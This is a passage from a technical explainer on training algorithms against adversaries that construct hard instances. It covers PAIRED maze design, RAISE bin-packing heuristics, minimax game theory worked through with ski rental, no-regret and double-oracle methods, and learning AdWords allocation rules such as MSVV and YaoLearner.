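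A relative score requires a reference value for every instance the adversary constructs. Zuzic and colleagues calculate this value for AdWords with a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. In many other settings, nobody knows the best possible result.

### PAIRED and the unsolvable maze

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports this difficulty in training agents to navigate mazes. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. An adversary built each maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then one block at a time. When trained to minimise the agent's reward, the adversary learned to wall off the goal. An unsolvable maze gives zero reward whatever the agent does, just as an all-zero table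 of bids gives zero revenue.

Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze as the agent under training, the protagonist. The adversary maximises the regret:

regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

In theory, regret compares an agent with the best possible one, which the antagonist approximates. Both agents run through each maze several times, and the program compares the antagonist's best result with the protagonist's average to make the estimate less noisy. Both agents score zero on an unsolvable maze, so its regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by building it.

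If reaching the goal sooner earns a higher reward, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary needs a slightly harder one, so the difficulty rises as the agents improve.

Dennis and colleagues show with a small example that minimising regret can also lead to a different choice of policy (a rule for choosing actions) than maximising the lowest reward. One policy earns 0 in both of two environments. Another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The first policy has the better lowest reward but much higher regret, because it can fall short of the best available result by 100, and the other policy by only 1.

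They prove a more general version for tasks where the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the variation within either. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then any policy that minimises the worst-case regret does too. They also prove that PAIRED produces such a policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the protagonist can't improve by changing its behaviour, and the adversary and antagonist can't improve by changing theirs together. They do not prove that training reaches this equilibrium.

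In their experiments, agents trained with PAIRED solved 40% of trials in a human-designed labyrinth and 18% in a harder maze. Agents trained against the reward-minimising adversary solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. In another test, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. After the researchers removed the limit on these forces, the reward-minimising adversary kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task possible.

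Later work found that PAIRED often performs much worse than its theory predicts. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) compared PAIRED with Prioritized Level Replay, which generates mazes at random, keeps those that seem most useful for training, and returns to them often. Agents trained with Prioritized Level Replay for less than 250 million steps did better than PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion. In a car-racing simulation, the PAIRED adversary settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist never learned to drive well. *PACE* (2026) describes Prioritized Level Replay as a response to the inefficiency of training an antagonist.

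This failure shows the weakness of using another learner's reward as the reference. A high estimated regret may only mean that the two agents have learned different things, and a solvable maze that defeats both has an estimated regret of zero. Jiang and colleagues note that one generally can't know the true regret without knowing the best achievable reward. One of their estimates uses the highest reward the agent has earned so far on the same maze. They also warn that random generation may fail when useful instances are rare, as they appear to be in AdWords.

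Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, traced some of the trouble to the adversary's task. It has to set more than 169 values to build a maze and receives a single reward at the end, so it tends to settle on a narrow range of designs. They added a bonus for varied behaviour and trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. On 12 test mazes, the average share of trials solved was:

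| Training method | Trials solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation only | 18% |
| PAIRED with the bonus only | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Improved Prioritized Level Replay | 64% |

So training on mazes built by an adversary can work nearly as well as training on well-chosen random ones, but only with considerable help. The best combination also varied between tasks. In the car-racing simulation, PAIRED worked better when the two agents imitated each other, and this version beat the replay method.

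Even when regret can be measured exactly, some of it may be impossible to remove, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Once the agent has reduced its worst-case regret as far as it can, the adversary keeps choosing environments where no improvement is possible, and learning stops even if the agent still performs badly elsewhere. They propose a stricter objective that continues to improve the agent in other environments.

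The competitive ratio also doesn't measure how well an algorithm does on easier instances. Even the best AdWords algorithm earns only about 63% of the offline optimum on the hardest instances, because the offline optimum is computed with knowledge of the future. Two algorithms could both have this competitive ratio while one earns 70% of the optimum on easy instances and the other earns 100%. An adversary that looks only for the lowest ratio would not reveal this difference.

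### The case for a finite radius

A developer may not want protection against every instance. Yoshinaga and Kawase (2026), in *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio*, write that algorithms designed only for a good competitive ratio are often too cautious and perform poorly in practice. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, writes that worst-case analysis is often pessimistic, particularly when the hardest instances are pathological or brittle.

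Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, therefore keep the adversary close to the training instances. Their main test is online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time. The algorithm must immediately put each item into a bin with enough room or open a new bin, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. A language model writes heuristics, which here are short programs that choose a bin for each item. The objective is

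max_h min_(s′ ∈ B_ε(S)) eval(h, s′)

Here h is a heuristic, S is the set of training instances, and eval measures performance (higher is better). B_ε(S) contains every instance within distance ε of at least one training instance. Each instance is described by a list of numbers, and the distance between two instances is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries.

At a radius of zero, the adversary can only choose among the training instances. The objective is then close to that of ordinary heuristic design, except that it uses the worst result instead of the average. As the radius grows without limit, the adversary can reach every possible instance, as in the approach of Zuzic and colleagues.

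The radii in the experiments run from 0.001 to 0.010. They are larger than they look if the list gives the share of items at each of the 200 possible sizes, as the method's formulas suggest, because most of those shares are very small. A radius of 0.001 would then let the adversary change the sizes of 10% of the items. A radius of 0.010 would let it change all of them, and so would cover every mixture of item sizes, much as a radius of 1 covers every table of bids.

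The adversary describes an instance with 18 numbers. Seventeen shape the mixture of item sizes, and the last changes the number of items by up to 10%, which changing the sizes alone could not do. If the mixture lies outside the radius, the program moves it back to the boundary. After every five rounds of new heuristics, the adversary searches for an instance on which the current best heuristic does badly. The program adds this instance to the set and rescores all the heuristics.

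This procedure departs from the stated objective in two ways. The program ranks heuristics by their average score, because ranking them by their lowest score made the search unstable. The adversary also tries only 8 candidates in each of 4 rounds, so it could easily miss the worst instance within the radius.

Liu and colleagues trained on five instances from one family of item sizes and tested on five other families. They compared RAISE with Best Fit, a classic rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, and with EoH, an earlier method in which a language model improves heuristics on a fixed training set. Waste is the number of extra bins as a percentage of a lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. For 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, the results were:

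| Method | Average waste over the five families | Waste on the method's worst family |
|---|---|---|
| EoH | 4.776% | 6.308% |
| Best Fit | 1.948% | 3.006% |
| RAISE, radius 0.001 | 2.859% | 4.225% |
| RAISE, radius 0.002 | 1.671% | 2.914% |
| RAISE, radius 0.005 | 2.021% | 3.402% |
| RAISE, radius 0.010 | 1.930% | 2.803% |

RAISE did much better than EoH at all four radii, which suggests that training on harder instances helps when conditions change. But its average waste was lower than Best Fit's at only two of the four radii, and at a radius of 0.010 the difference was 0.018 percentage points. Waste did not rise or fall steadily with the radius, so some of the variation may come from luck in the search for heuristics. A developer would need separate test data to pick the best radius fairly.

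A radius of 0.002 gave the best averages, but the largest radius had the best worst-family result. The figures for each family are also averages over several randomly generated instances, so they do not show how a heuristic would perform on the hardest sequence of items, within the radius or outside it.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method without the limit on the radius. Averaged over 12 combinations of capacity and number of items, waste was 1.95% for the full method, 2.01% without the limit, and 2.10% for Best Fit. Another version, which skipped the step that moves mixtures back to the boundary, had 5.96% waste. The descriptions of the two altered versions overlap so much that it is hard to tell why their results differ, and the benefit of limiting the radius could be anything from negligible to large.

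Part of any benefit from limiting the radius may come from how they measure waste, because the lower bound they compare against is not always achievable. If every item has size 101 and a bin holds 200, no two items fit together, so 5,000 items need 5,000 bins. The lower bound is only 2,525, so the waste is 98% for every algorithm, even a perfect one. An unrestricted adversary would tend to choose such instances, for the same reason that it would set every bid to zero when minimising revenue. Limiting the radius can prevent this, but so could a better reference value.

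A developer can also combine the two goals without ignoring everything outside a chosen set. Yoshinaga and Kawase build on a measure that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It starts with a set of expected instances and a guarantee that the real instance will belong to that set with probability at least 1 − δ. If c is an algorithm's competitive ratio on the expected set and r is its ratio over all instances, then its highest possible average ratio is

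(1 − δ) · c + δ · r

For a minimization problem, where lower ratios are better, suppose one algorithm has c = 1.2 and r = 3, and a more cautious one has c = 1.5 and r = 1.6. If the expected set is 90% reliable, the first algorithm scores 1.38 and the cautious one 1.51. At 60% reliability, the cautious algorithm is better, scoring 1.54 against 1.92. An adversary with a finite radius could help estimate c, but estimating r still requires an adversary that can construct any instance.

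## The zero-sum game between algorithms and instances

When an adversary can build any instance and a program can score any algorithm on it, the search for the best worst-case algorithm becomes a zero-sum game in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks an instance. Game theory explains why the best algorithm may have to make some choices at random, and why training it on a fixed set of hard instances may not be enough.

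### The payoff matrix

The game's payoff matrix has a row for each deterministic algorithm and a column for each instance. Each entry is a loss, which the algorithm player tries to minimise and the adversary tries to maximise. In cost-minimisation problems, the loss is the algorithm's cost divided by the offline optimum, so an algorithm that matches the optimum has a loss of 1. For AdWords, the loss can be the share of the offline optimum that the algorithm fails to earn.

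This table is usually far too large to write down. Even if each of the 125 bids in a 25-by-5 AdWords instance could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2¹²⁵ columns, or about 4 × 10³⁷.

A player who always picks the same row or column uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over rows or columns. The algorithm player's mixed strategy is a randomised algorithm, and the adversary's is a distribution over instances. The adversary knows the algorithm's probabilities but not the outcome of the random choice. If it knew the outcome too, it could respond to the chosen row, and randomising would not help.

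### Ski rental by hand

Ski rental is a classic online problem small enough to solve on paper. Skis cost 1 a day to rent and B to buy, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. Suppose B is 2. Someone who knew the length in advance would pay 1 for a one-day season, by renting, and 2 for any longer season.

A skier who buys at once always pays 2. One who plans to buy on day two pays 1 if the season lasts one day, and 1 + 2 = 3 if it lasts longer. Dividing by the offline optimum gives these losses:

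| Rule | One-day season | Long season |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | 2 | 1 |
| Buy on day two | 1 | 1.5 |

Waiting longer is no better in a one-day season and gives a ratio of at least 2 in a long enough season, so the other rules don't affect the solution.

A skier who plans to buy on day x pays k if the season lasts k < x days, and x − 1 + B otherwise. Zuzic and colleagues print the cost as min(k, B + x − 1), which is wrong when the season ends soon after the skier buys. By that formula, buying on the first day would be optimal in every season, with a ratio of 1.

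The best pure rule is to buy on day two, which guarantees a ratio of 1.5. A random choice can do better. If the skier buys at once with probability p, the expected ratio is

- 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p in a one-day season
- p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 0.5p in a long season

Raising p makes the result worse for the one-day season and better for the long season, so the higher of the two values is lowest where they are equal. Both are 4/3 at p = 1/3.

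The adversary can do the same calculation. If the season lasts one day with probability q, buying at once has an expected ratio of 1 + q, and buying on day two has an expected ratio of 1.5 − 0.5q. These are equal at q = 1/3, so the hardest distribution gives a one-day season with probability 1/3 and a long season with probability 2/3. These probabilities match the skier's because the table is symmetric.

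For a larger purchase price, the skier can again choose probabilities that give the same expected ratio c for every season length. Let pₖ be the probability of buying on day k, and Sₖ the probability of not having bought by the end of that day. Extending the season from k − 1 days to k raises the expected cost by B·pₖ + Sₖ, because the skier either buys that day or may still be renting. The offline optimum rises by 1 for each day up to day B, so the ratio stays at c if B·pₖ + Sₖ = c on each of those days. Comparing one day with the next then gives

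pₖ₊₁ = pₖ · B/(B − 1)

The skier therefore becomes more likely to buy each day, and has certainly bought by day B. Making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

c = 1 / (1 − (1 − 1/B)^B)

For B = 2 this is 4/3, as before. For B = 10 it is about 1.54, and the probability of buying rises from 6% on the first day to 15% on the tenth. The best deterministic rule has a ratio of 2 − 1/B, which is 1.9 for B = 10. As B grows, c tends to e/(e − 1), about 1.58, while the best deterministic ratio tends to 2.

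### The minimax theorem and Yao's lemma

With pure strategies, the outcome depends on who moves first. A skier who commits to one rule can guarantee only 1.5, because the adversary will respond with a long season. An adversary who commits to one season can force only 1, because the skier will pick the right rule for it. With mixed strategies, both players can guarantee 4/3, so the order doesn't matter.

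John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every finite zero-sum game. If M(P, Q) is the expected loss when the algorithm player uses the mixed strategy P and the adversary uses Q, then

min_P max_Q M(P, Q) = max_Q min_P M(P, Q)

This common number is the value of the game. The algorithm player can sometimes reach it without randomising. When AdWords bids are small compared with the budgets, a deterministic algorithm achieves the best possible guarantee, because it can hedge by dividing similar slots among the advertisers.

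Andrew Yao applied the minimax theorem to algorithms in 1977. By Yao's lemma, for any distribution over instances, the best deterministic algorithm's average loss is a lower bound on the worst-case expected loss of every randomised algorithm. A randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best deterministic algorithm, and its expected loss on its worst instance is at least as high as its average. For the hardest distribution, the minimax theorem makes the lower bound equal to the best randomised algorithm's worst-case expected loss.

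Researchers use the lemma to prove limits on randomised algorithms without examining each one. If one-day and long seasons are equally likely, buying on day two is the best rule, with an average ratio of 1.25, so no randomised rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.25. The hardest distribution raises this limit to 4/3, which proves that the skier's mixture is optimal.

For AdWords, Zuzic and colleagues describe a distribution in which all advertisers bid at first, then drop out in a random order, so the algorithm can't tell whose budget to use first. This proves that no algorithm can beat the 63% guarantee on large enough instances.

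### Why the hardest distribution is not enough

Training an algorithm on the hardest distribution may not produce the optimal algorithm. In ski rental, buying at once, buying on day two, and every mixture of the two average a ratio of 4/3 against that distribution. Training therefore does not favor the optimal mixture, and could end with buying at once, whose worst-case ratio is 2, or buying on day two, whose worst-case ratio is 1.5.

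Changing the distribution slightly doesn't help, because no distribution makes the optimal mixture the only best response. If one-day seasons are a little more common, the best response is to buy on day two, and if they are a little less common, it is to buy at once.

In 2018, Weiwei Kong and colleagues trained an AdWords algorithm on distributions that experts had designed to be hard. Zuzic and colleagues call this problem a fatal flaw of relying on the hardest distribution, and say that it occurs in AdWords. Kong and colleagues had recognised it and combined several kinds of training instance, but doing so requires someone who already understands the algorithmic problem well. Zuzic and colleagues concluded that a method starting from scratch has to find both players' strategies.

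### No-regret dynamics

In ski rental, the players cycle if they take turns making their best response, which is the obvious way to find both. If the skier buys at once, the adversary picks a one-day season. The skier then switches to buying on day two, the adversary switches to a long season, and the skier goes back to buying at once.

The players can escape this cycle by taking earlier rounds into account. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, describe a method now known as multiplicative weights. Every row starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm player picks rows with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, the program multiplies each row's weight by β, a number slightly below 1, raised to the power of that row's loss. Rows that would have done badly become less likely, but none disappears after a single bad round.

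The method needs losses between 0 and 1, so for ski rental we can subtract 1 from each ratio. With β = 0.8 and an adversary that always picks the worse season, the first seven rounds are:

| Round | Probability of buying at once | Ratio in a one-day season | Ratio in a long season | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 1.250 | One day |
| 2 | 0.444 | 1.444 | 1.278 | One day |
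| 3 | 0.390 | 1.390 | 1.305 | One day |
| 4 | 0.339 | 1.339 | 1.331 | One day |
| 5 | 0.291 | 1.291 | 1.355 | Long |
| 6 | 0.314 | 1.314 | 1.343 | Long |
| 7 | 0.339 | 1.339 | 1.331 | One day |

Round 7 has the same probabilities as round 4, so the pattern repeats from there. The skier stays close to the optimal probability of 1/3. The adversary picks one season at a time, but in the repeating part a third of its seasons last one day, which matches the hardest distribution exactly. With β closer to 1, the swings are smaller but take longer to appear.

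The method has a guarantee for any sequence of instances. With n rows and T rounds, and a suitable β, the algorithm player's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed row in hindsight by at most

√(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T

This excess is called regret, and the method is called no-regret because the limit shrinks to zero as T grows. (In the maze experiments, regret meant the difference between two agents' rewards in the same maze.) If the adversary makes an exact best response every round, the average of the algorithm player's probabilities has a worst-case loss within this limit of the game's value. The frequencies of the adversary's choices form a distribution that is hardest to within the same limit. Freund and Schapire also use this result to give a short proof of von Neumann's theorem, since the advantage of moving second can't exceed a limit that shrinks to zero.

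For the two ski rental rules, 1,000 rounds guarantee a ratio within 0.038 of 4/3, and guaranteeing one within 0.01 takes about 14,000. The number of rounds needed depends much less on the number of rows than on the accuracy. A game with a million rows needs only about 20 times as many rounds as a game with two, although the program updates a million weights in each round.

Freund and Schapire apply the same idea to boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The rows are classifiers, the columns are training examples, and the loss is 1 for a mistake. Suppose that for every weighting of the examples, some classifier has a weighted error of at most 40%. The minimax theorem then implies that the classifiers can be weighted so that, on each example, those that are wrong hold at most 40% of the total weight. A vote with those weights therefore gets every training example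 right. This means that if some classifier does slightly better than chance on average under every weighting of the examples, a combination of classifiers can achieve a perfect worst-case result on the training set.

### Fictitious play

Brown proposed an older method, fictitious play, in 1951. In each round, each player chooses a pure best response to the frequencies of the other's past choices. Robinson proved in the same year that these frequencies approach optimal strategies in every zero-sum game. The resulting strategy mixes a player's choices from all rounds according to their frequencies, since the last choice may be poor by itself.

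Fictitious play can converge extremely slowly. The usual measure is the duality gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after t rounds the gap is at most proportional to 1/√t. A 2014 counterexample depended on choosing among tied best responses in the most harmful way, so the conjecture could still have held for games without ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the conjecture with a game that has ten options per player and no ties after the first round. In that game, the gap shrinks no faster than 1/t^(1/3).

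Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, show that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player in which the gap shrinks as 1/t^(1/k). With k = 8, each player has 76 options, and reducing the gap tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. Under the guarantee for multiplicative weights, the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds in any game.

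Even when the gap shrinks, the strategies may keep changing. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied games in which a player has a region of optimal strategies, all of which use every option. If the player starts without prior beliefs, the frequencies approach the region but never settle at one point in it. This does little harm to the result, since every point in the region is optimal, but a developer can't wait for the strategy to stop changing before ending training.

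### Double oracle and PSRO

Multiplicative weights needs a weight for every row, which is impossible when the rows are all the algorithms a computer could run. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle method, which keeps only a small part of the table. The problem was to plan a robot's path to a goal when an opponent has hidden sensors along the way. With two sensors and 100 possible positions, the opponent has 4,950 options, and the robot has a vast number of paths.

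The method starts with a few options for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game exactly, which gives a mixed strategy for each player.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's mixed strategy, searching all the options in the full game.
3. Add these responses to the small game, and stop if neither player can improve.

An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response. Ordinary path-planning software can do this for the robot, because once the sensor probabilities are fixed, it only has to find the path with the lowest expected exposure.

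The program solves ski rental in three rounds. Suppose the small game starts with only buying at once and a long season, which gives a ratio of 1. The adversary's best response to buying at once is a one-day season, so the program adds it. The adversary now plays that season, and the skier's best response is to buy on day two. Once the small game contains both rules and both seasons, its solution is the 4/3 mixture, and neither player can improve.

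Each round also bounds the value of the full game. The skier's best response to the adversary's mixture gives a lower bound, and the adversary's best response to the skier's mixture gives an upper bound. These were 1 and 2 in the first two rounds and met at 4/3 in the third. McMahan and colleagues found that their methods solved path-planning problems at least ten times faster than solving the full game directly. In one example, the optimal mixture put about 99% of its weight on four of the opponent's 32 possible sensor placements, so a small collection of instances can be nearly as hard as the full set.

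Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the double oracle algorithm must end in any finite game, because every round except the last adds at least one new option. In practice it often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. But they constructed games where it needs exponentially many. In one, both players pick a whole number, and the bigger number scores 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. The solution is to pick the highest number allowed. But a best response is never more than one above the highest number already in the small game, so that highest number rises by at most one each round. With 20-bit numbers, if both players start in the lower half of the range, the algorithm takes more than half a million rounds.

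Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend the double oracle method to neural networks. The program stores a growing pool of networks for each player and estimates the small table by playing each network against every network in the opponent's pool. It then computes a mixed strategy for each pool and trains a new network against the opponent's mixture, usually by reinforcement learning. Researchers have used versions of this method for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and for the computer game StarCraft.

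### Which guarantees fail for neural networks

Most of these guarantees depend on exact best responses. In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale explicitly assume that, given any mixture of rows, one can efficiently find the column with the highest loss. For AdWords or a deep network, the search may miss the worst instance.

If the adversary always finds an instance whose loss is within η of the worst, the proof for multiplicative weights still works, and the final guarantee is weaker by η. But nobody knows η. In ski rental, an adversary that never tried one-day seasons would find a worst-case ratio of 1 for buying immediately, when the true worst case is 2.

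Stopping rules have the same weakness. In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) track how much each player could gain by deviating, but they have to estimate this from approximate best responses, so the estimate can be too low. When PSRO finds no better response, either none exists or the training failed to find one.

Approximation also limits the use of Yao's lemma. The lower bound requires the best algorithm for a distribution, and a trained network may not be the best. If a network averages 1.4 on some distribution of seasons, a better rule might average 1.2, so 1.4 is not a proven lower bound. But if an algorithm does badly on an instance, its worst case is at least that bad, no matter how the adversary found the instance.

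Zuzic and colleagues also change the update rule. They adjust the algorithm network by gradient descent, so they say their method only loosely follows no-regret dynamics. The guarantee for multiplicative weights applies to probabilities over a fixed list of algorithms, not to the parameters of a network. Arora and colleagues show that either the average of all rounds or the single best round gives a near-optimal strategy. But averaging the parameters of two networks can produce a network that behaves like neither. To use the average, a developer would have to store the networks from many rounds and pick one at random for each instance. Choosing the best round avoids this, but it requires knowing each network's true worst case.

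### Comparison with robust optimisation

The robust optimisation objective describes the same kind of game, but it is minimised over a single fixed set of parameters, while game theory also allows the trained system to randomise. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, randomising gives no advantage. The loss is convex in the weights, so on every input, the loss at the average of two sets of weights is never higher than the average of their losses, which is the expected loss of choosing between them at random.

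Deep networks don't have this property, so randomising might help even against small perturbations. Suppose one network misclassifies an image only when the adversary brightens it, and another only when the adversary darkens it. The adversary can fool either network alone, but if the system picks one of them at random after the adversary has committed to a change, the attack succeeds only half the time.

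In 2021, Laurent Meunier and colleagues argued that both the classifier and the adversary in this game need to randomise. They proved that the order of moves no longer matters when both can, and they proposed algorithms for training a mixture of classifiers. The benefit depends on hiding the random choice, and an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly will soon succeed. RobustBench's rules exclude such randomised classifiers.

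With bounded perturbations, the data supply the distribution of examples, but with constructed instances, the only distribution over instances is the adversary's mixed strategy, which is part of the game's solution.

### Comparison with generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also train two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into imitation data, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. The generator's target is fixed from the start, because its output should match the distribution of real data. An adversary that constructs instances has no fixed target, because the instances it should construct depend on the algorithm's current weaknesses.

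Mode collapse, a well-known failure of GANs, is useful here. It occurs when the generator produces only the few kinds of output that best fool the current discriminator, and GAN developers work hard to prevent it. Zuzic and colleagues want their adversary to collapse quickly onto the single worst instance, because no-regret dynamics require a best response in every round. The variety of instances comes from the sequence of rounds, as in the ski rental table.

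The game also differs from GAN training in how it ends. A GAN's discriminator can only guess at random against a perfect generator, so its task becomes trivial. Zuzic and colleagues point out that finding hard instances remains difficult even when the algorithm is optimal. This is true of AdWords, where most instances are easy for a good algorithm. It is not true of ski rental with a purchase price of 2, because every season is equally bad for the optimal mixture and the adversary doesn't have to search for a hard one.

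Training only against the adversary's latest output can bring back the cycle between the two ski rental rules. Ke and colleagues criticize an earlier GAN-style system for training algorithms on these grounds, because it did not keep a lasting pool of strategies for either player. If the program stores old instances and keeps testing new algorithms on them, an algorithm can't gain by losing the ability to handle an earlier instance.

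## Learning an advertising algorithm against a network that writes whole instances

AdWords is a convenient problem for testing this kind of training because theorists already know the best possible guarantee and a short rule that achieves it. One can therefore compare whatever a network learns with the right answer.

### Greedy, Balance and MSVV

The simplest rule, Greedy, sells each slot to the advertiser who would pay the most for it. Greedy always earns at least half of the offline optimum, and the two-slot example with advertisers A and B shows that it can earn as little as half.

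Balance instead gives each slot to the bidder who has spent the smallest share of their budget. When all bids are the same size and small compared with the budgets, Balance guarantees 1 − 1/e of the offline optimum, or about 63%, which is the best guarantee any online algorithm can achieve. With unequal bids it can fail badly. Suppose A and B each have a budget of 100, and for each of 100 slots A bids 1 and B bids 0.01. Once A has bought one slot, B has to buy 100 to spend as much, so Balance gives B the other 99 slots and earns about 2 in total, while Greedy earns 100.

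The optimal rule, MSVV, combines the two. Its name comes from the initials of Mehta, Saberi, Vazirani and Vazirani, who published it in the 2000s. MSVV multiplies each bid by

1 − e^(−(1 − s))

where s is the share of the budget that the advertiser has already spent, and sells the slot to the highest result. The multiplier falls from 0.63 for an untouched budget to zero for an exhausted one. If A has spent 80% of their budget and bids 1, the result is 0.18. If B has spent 20% and bids 0.5, it is 0.28, so B gets the slot even though A would pay twice as much. At a bid of 0.3, B's result is 0.17 and the slot goes to A. When all bids are equal, MSVV makes the same choices as Balance. It guarantees 1 − 1/e for unequal bids too, as long as they are small compared with the budgets.

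### Training on hard instances that experts supplied

Kong, Liaw and colleagues (2019), in *A New Dog Learns Old Tricks*, asked whether reinforcement learning could rediscover these rules. Their network sees the bids for the current slot and the share of each budget spent so far. It then picks an advertiser or leaves the slot unsold, and its reward is the payment. (They print the MSVV multiplier as e^(1−s), which must be a slip. It would give the slot in the first example to A.)

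They took their training instances from proofs. The main one was the triangular instance, the distribution behind the 63% limit, in which the advertisers drop out one at a time in a random order. With five advertisers, budgets of 5 and 25 slots, Balance does as follows if it may divide slots between advertisers:

| Slots | Advertisers bidding 1 | Spent by each of them afterwards | Revenue from these slots |
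|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 6–10 | 4 | 2.25 | 5 |
| 11–15 | 3 | 3.92 | 5 |
| 16–20 | 2 | 5.00 | 2.17 |
| 21–25 | 1 | 5.00 | 0 |

The total is 17.17. Someone who knew the order in advance would sell each group of five slots to the advertiser about to drop out, and earn 25, so Balance earns 68.7% of the best possible total. With n advertisers, those who are still bidding after k groups have spent a share 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1) of their budgets, which is close to ln(n/(n − k)) when n is large. This share reaches 1 when k is about 63% of n, or (1 − 1/e)n. After that, the remaining bidders have no money, so Balance's fraction of the best possible total approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows.

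In the triangular instance, all the advertisers who are still bidding have spent the same amount, so Greedy with random tie-breaking does about as well as Balance. Training a network only on this instance therefore does little to teach it to use budgets. Kong and colleagues noticed this and added a second instance, thick-z, on which Greedy does badly.

In a version of thick-z with five advertisers, each with a budget of 20, D and E both bid 1 for each of the first 60 slots. A also bids for slots 1 to 20, B for 21 to 40, and C for 41 to 60. Only D bids for slots 61 to 80, and only E for 81 to 100. The best plan sells the first 60 slots to A, B and C, and earns 100. Random Greedy gives D and E each a third of the first 60 slots on average, so they have spent nearly everything by slot 60 and total revenue is about 60. Balance favours whichever of A, B and C has just arrived with a full budget,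 so D and E have each spent 14.07 by slot 60. They can still buy 5.93 slots each, and total revenue is 71.85.

The network was trained on a mixture of such instances and learned to favour advertisers who had spent less, although it did not reproduce Balance exactly. For unequal bids, Kong and colleagues used only the triangular instance and gave each advertiser a random weight that scaled both the budget and the bids. The network learned to require a higher bid from an advertiser who had already spent more, as MSVV does. It also worked on sequences much longer than the 100 slots it had trained on. But it only roughly matched MSVV, and Kong and colleagues left the search for "a more adversarial distribution" to future work.

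They trained on short sequences before long ones. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) later studied why this helps in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Policy Optimization for Online Combinatorial Optimization*. For a simpler problem, choosing the best of a series of candidates, they proved that practicing on a smaller version first gives the learner much better experience to start from. One smaller stage can be enough, although Kong and colleagues had used many. The analysis covers average performance over a distribution of instances, not the worst case.

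The larger limitation is the dependence on experts. In the online knapsack problem, items arrive one at a time and the algorithm must decide which to pack. Kong and colleagues knew of no established hard distribution for this problem, so as a first step they designed a simple one that mixes two kinds of sequence requiring different packing rules. A network given only the current item and the space left reached 73% of the optimum, and one also given a running summary of earlier items reached 95%. People had to work out both what would make the problem hard and what information about earlier items the network would need.

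### The parts of YaoLearner

Zuzic and colleagues set out to remove the need for experts. Aranyak Mehta, one of the inventors of MSVV, worked on both projects. Their method, YaoLearner, starts with only the objective and constraints of AdWords and must find both the hard instances and the algorithm. It has four parts: an algorithm network, an adversary network, a program that scores them, and a stored array of instances.

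The algorithm network handles one slot at a time. It may divide a slot, for instance by selling 60% to advertiser A and 40% to advertiser B, who pay those shares of their bids. This is a fractional relaxation of the original problem, in which each slot goes to a single advertiser. Dividing slots makes revenue change smoothly with the network's parameters almost everywhere. If slots couldn't be divided, a small change in the parameters would usually leave revenue the same and occasionally make it jump as a whole slot switched from one advertiser to another, so there would be no useful gradient.

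The relaxation also makes the problem easier. In the two-slot example, an algorithm that must sell the first slot whole can earn only 1 of a possible 2. An algorithm that sells half to each advertiser leaves A with half a budget for the second slot and earns 1.5. When bids are tiny compared with budgets, the difference nearly disappears, because an algorithm can divide a run of similar slots among the advertisers instead of splitting each slot. In the training instances, though, a bid can be as large as a fifth of a budget.

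The adversary network turns a list of random numbers into a complete table of bids for 25 slots and 5 advertisers.

To score a table, the program runs the algorithm network on it and divides the revenue by the offline optimum. It finds the optimum by solving a linear program. If xᵢⱼ is the share of slot j that advertiser i buys, vᵢⱼ the bid and Bᵢ the budget, the program maximises the total of all vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, under two limits:

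- the shares of each slot add up to at most 1
- each advertiser's payments add up to at most Bᵢ

This takes very little time for a table with 125 bids. The algorithm network is trained to raise the resulting ratio, and the adversary is trained to lower it.

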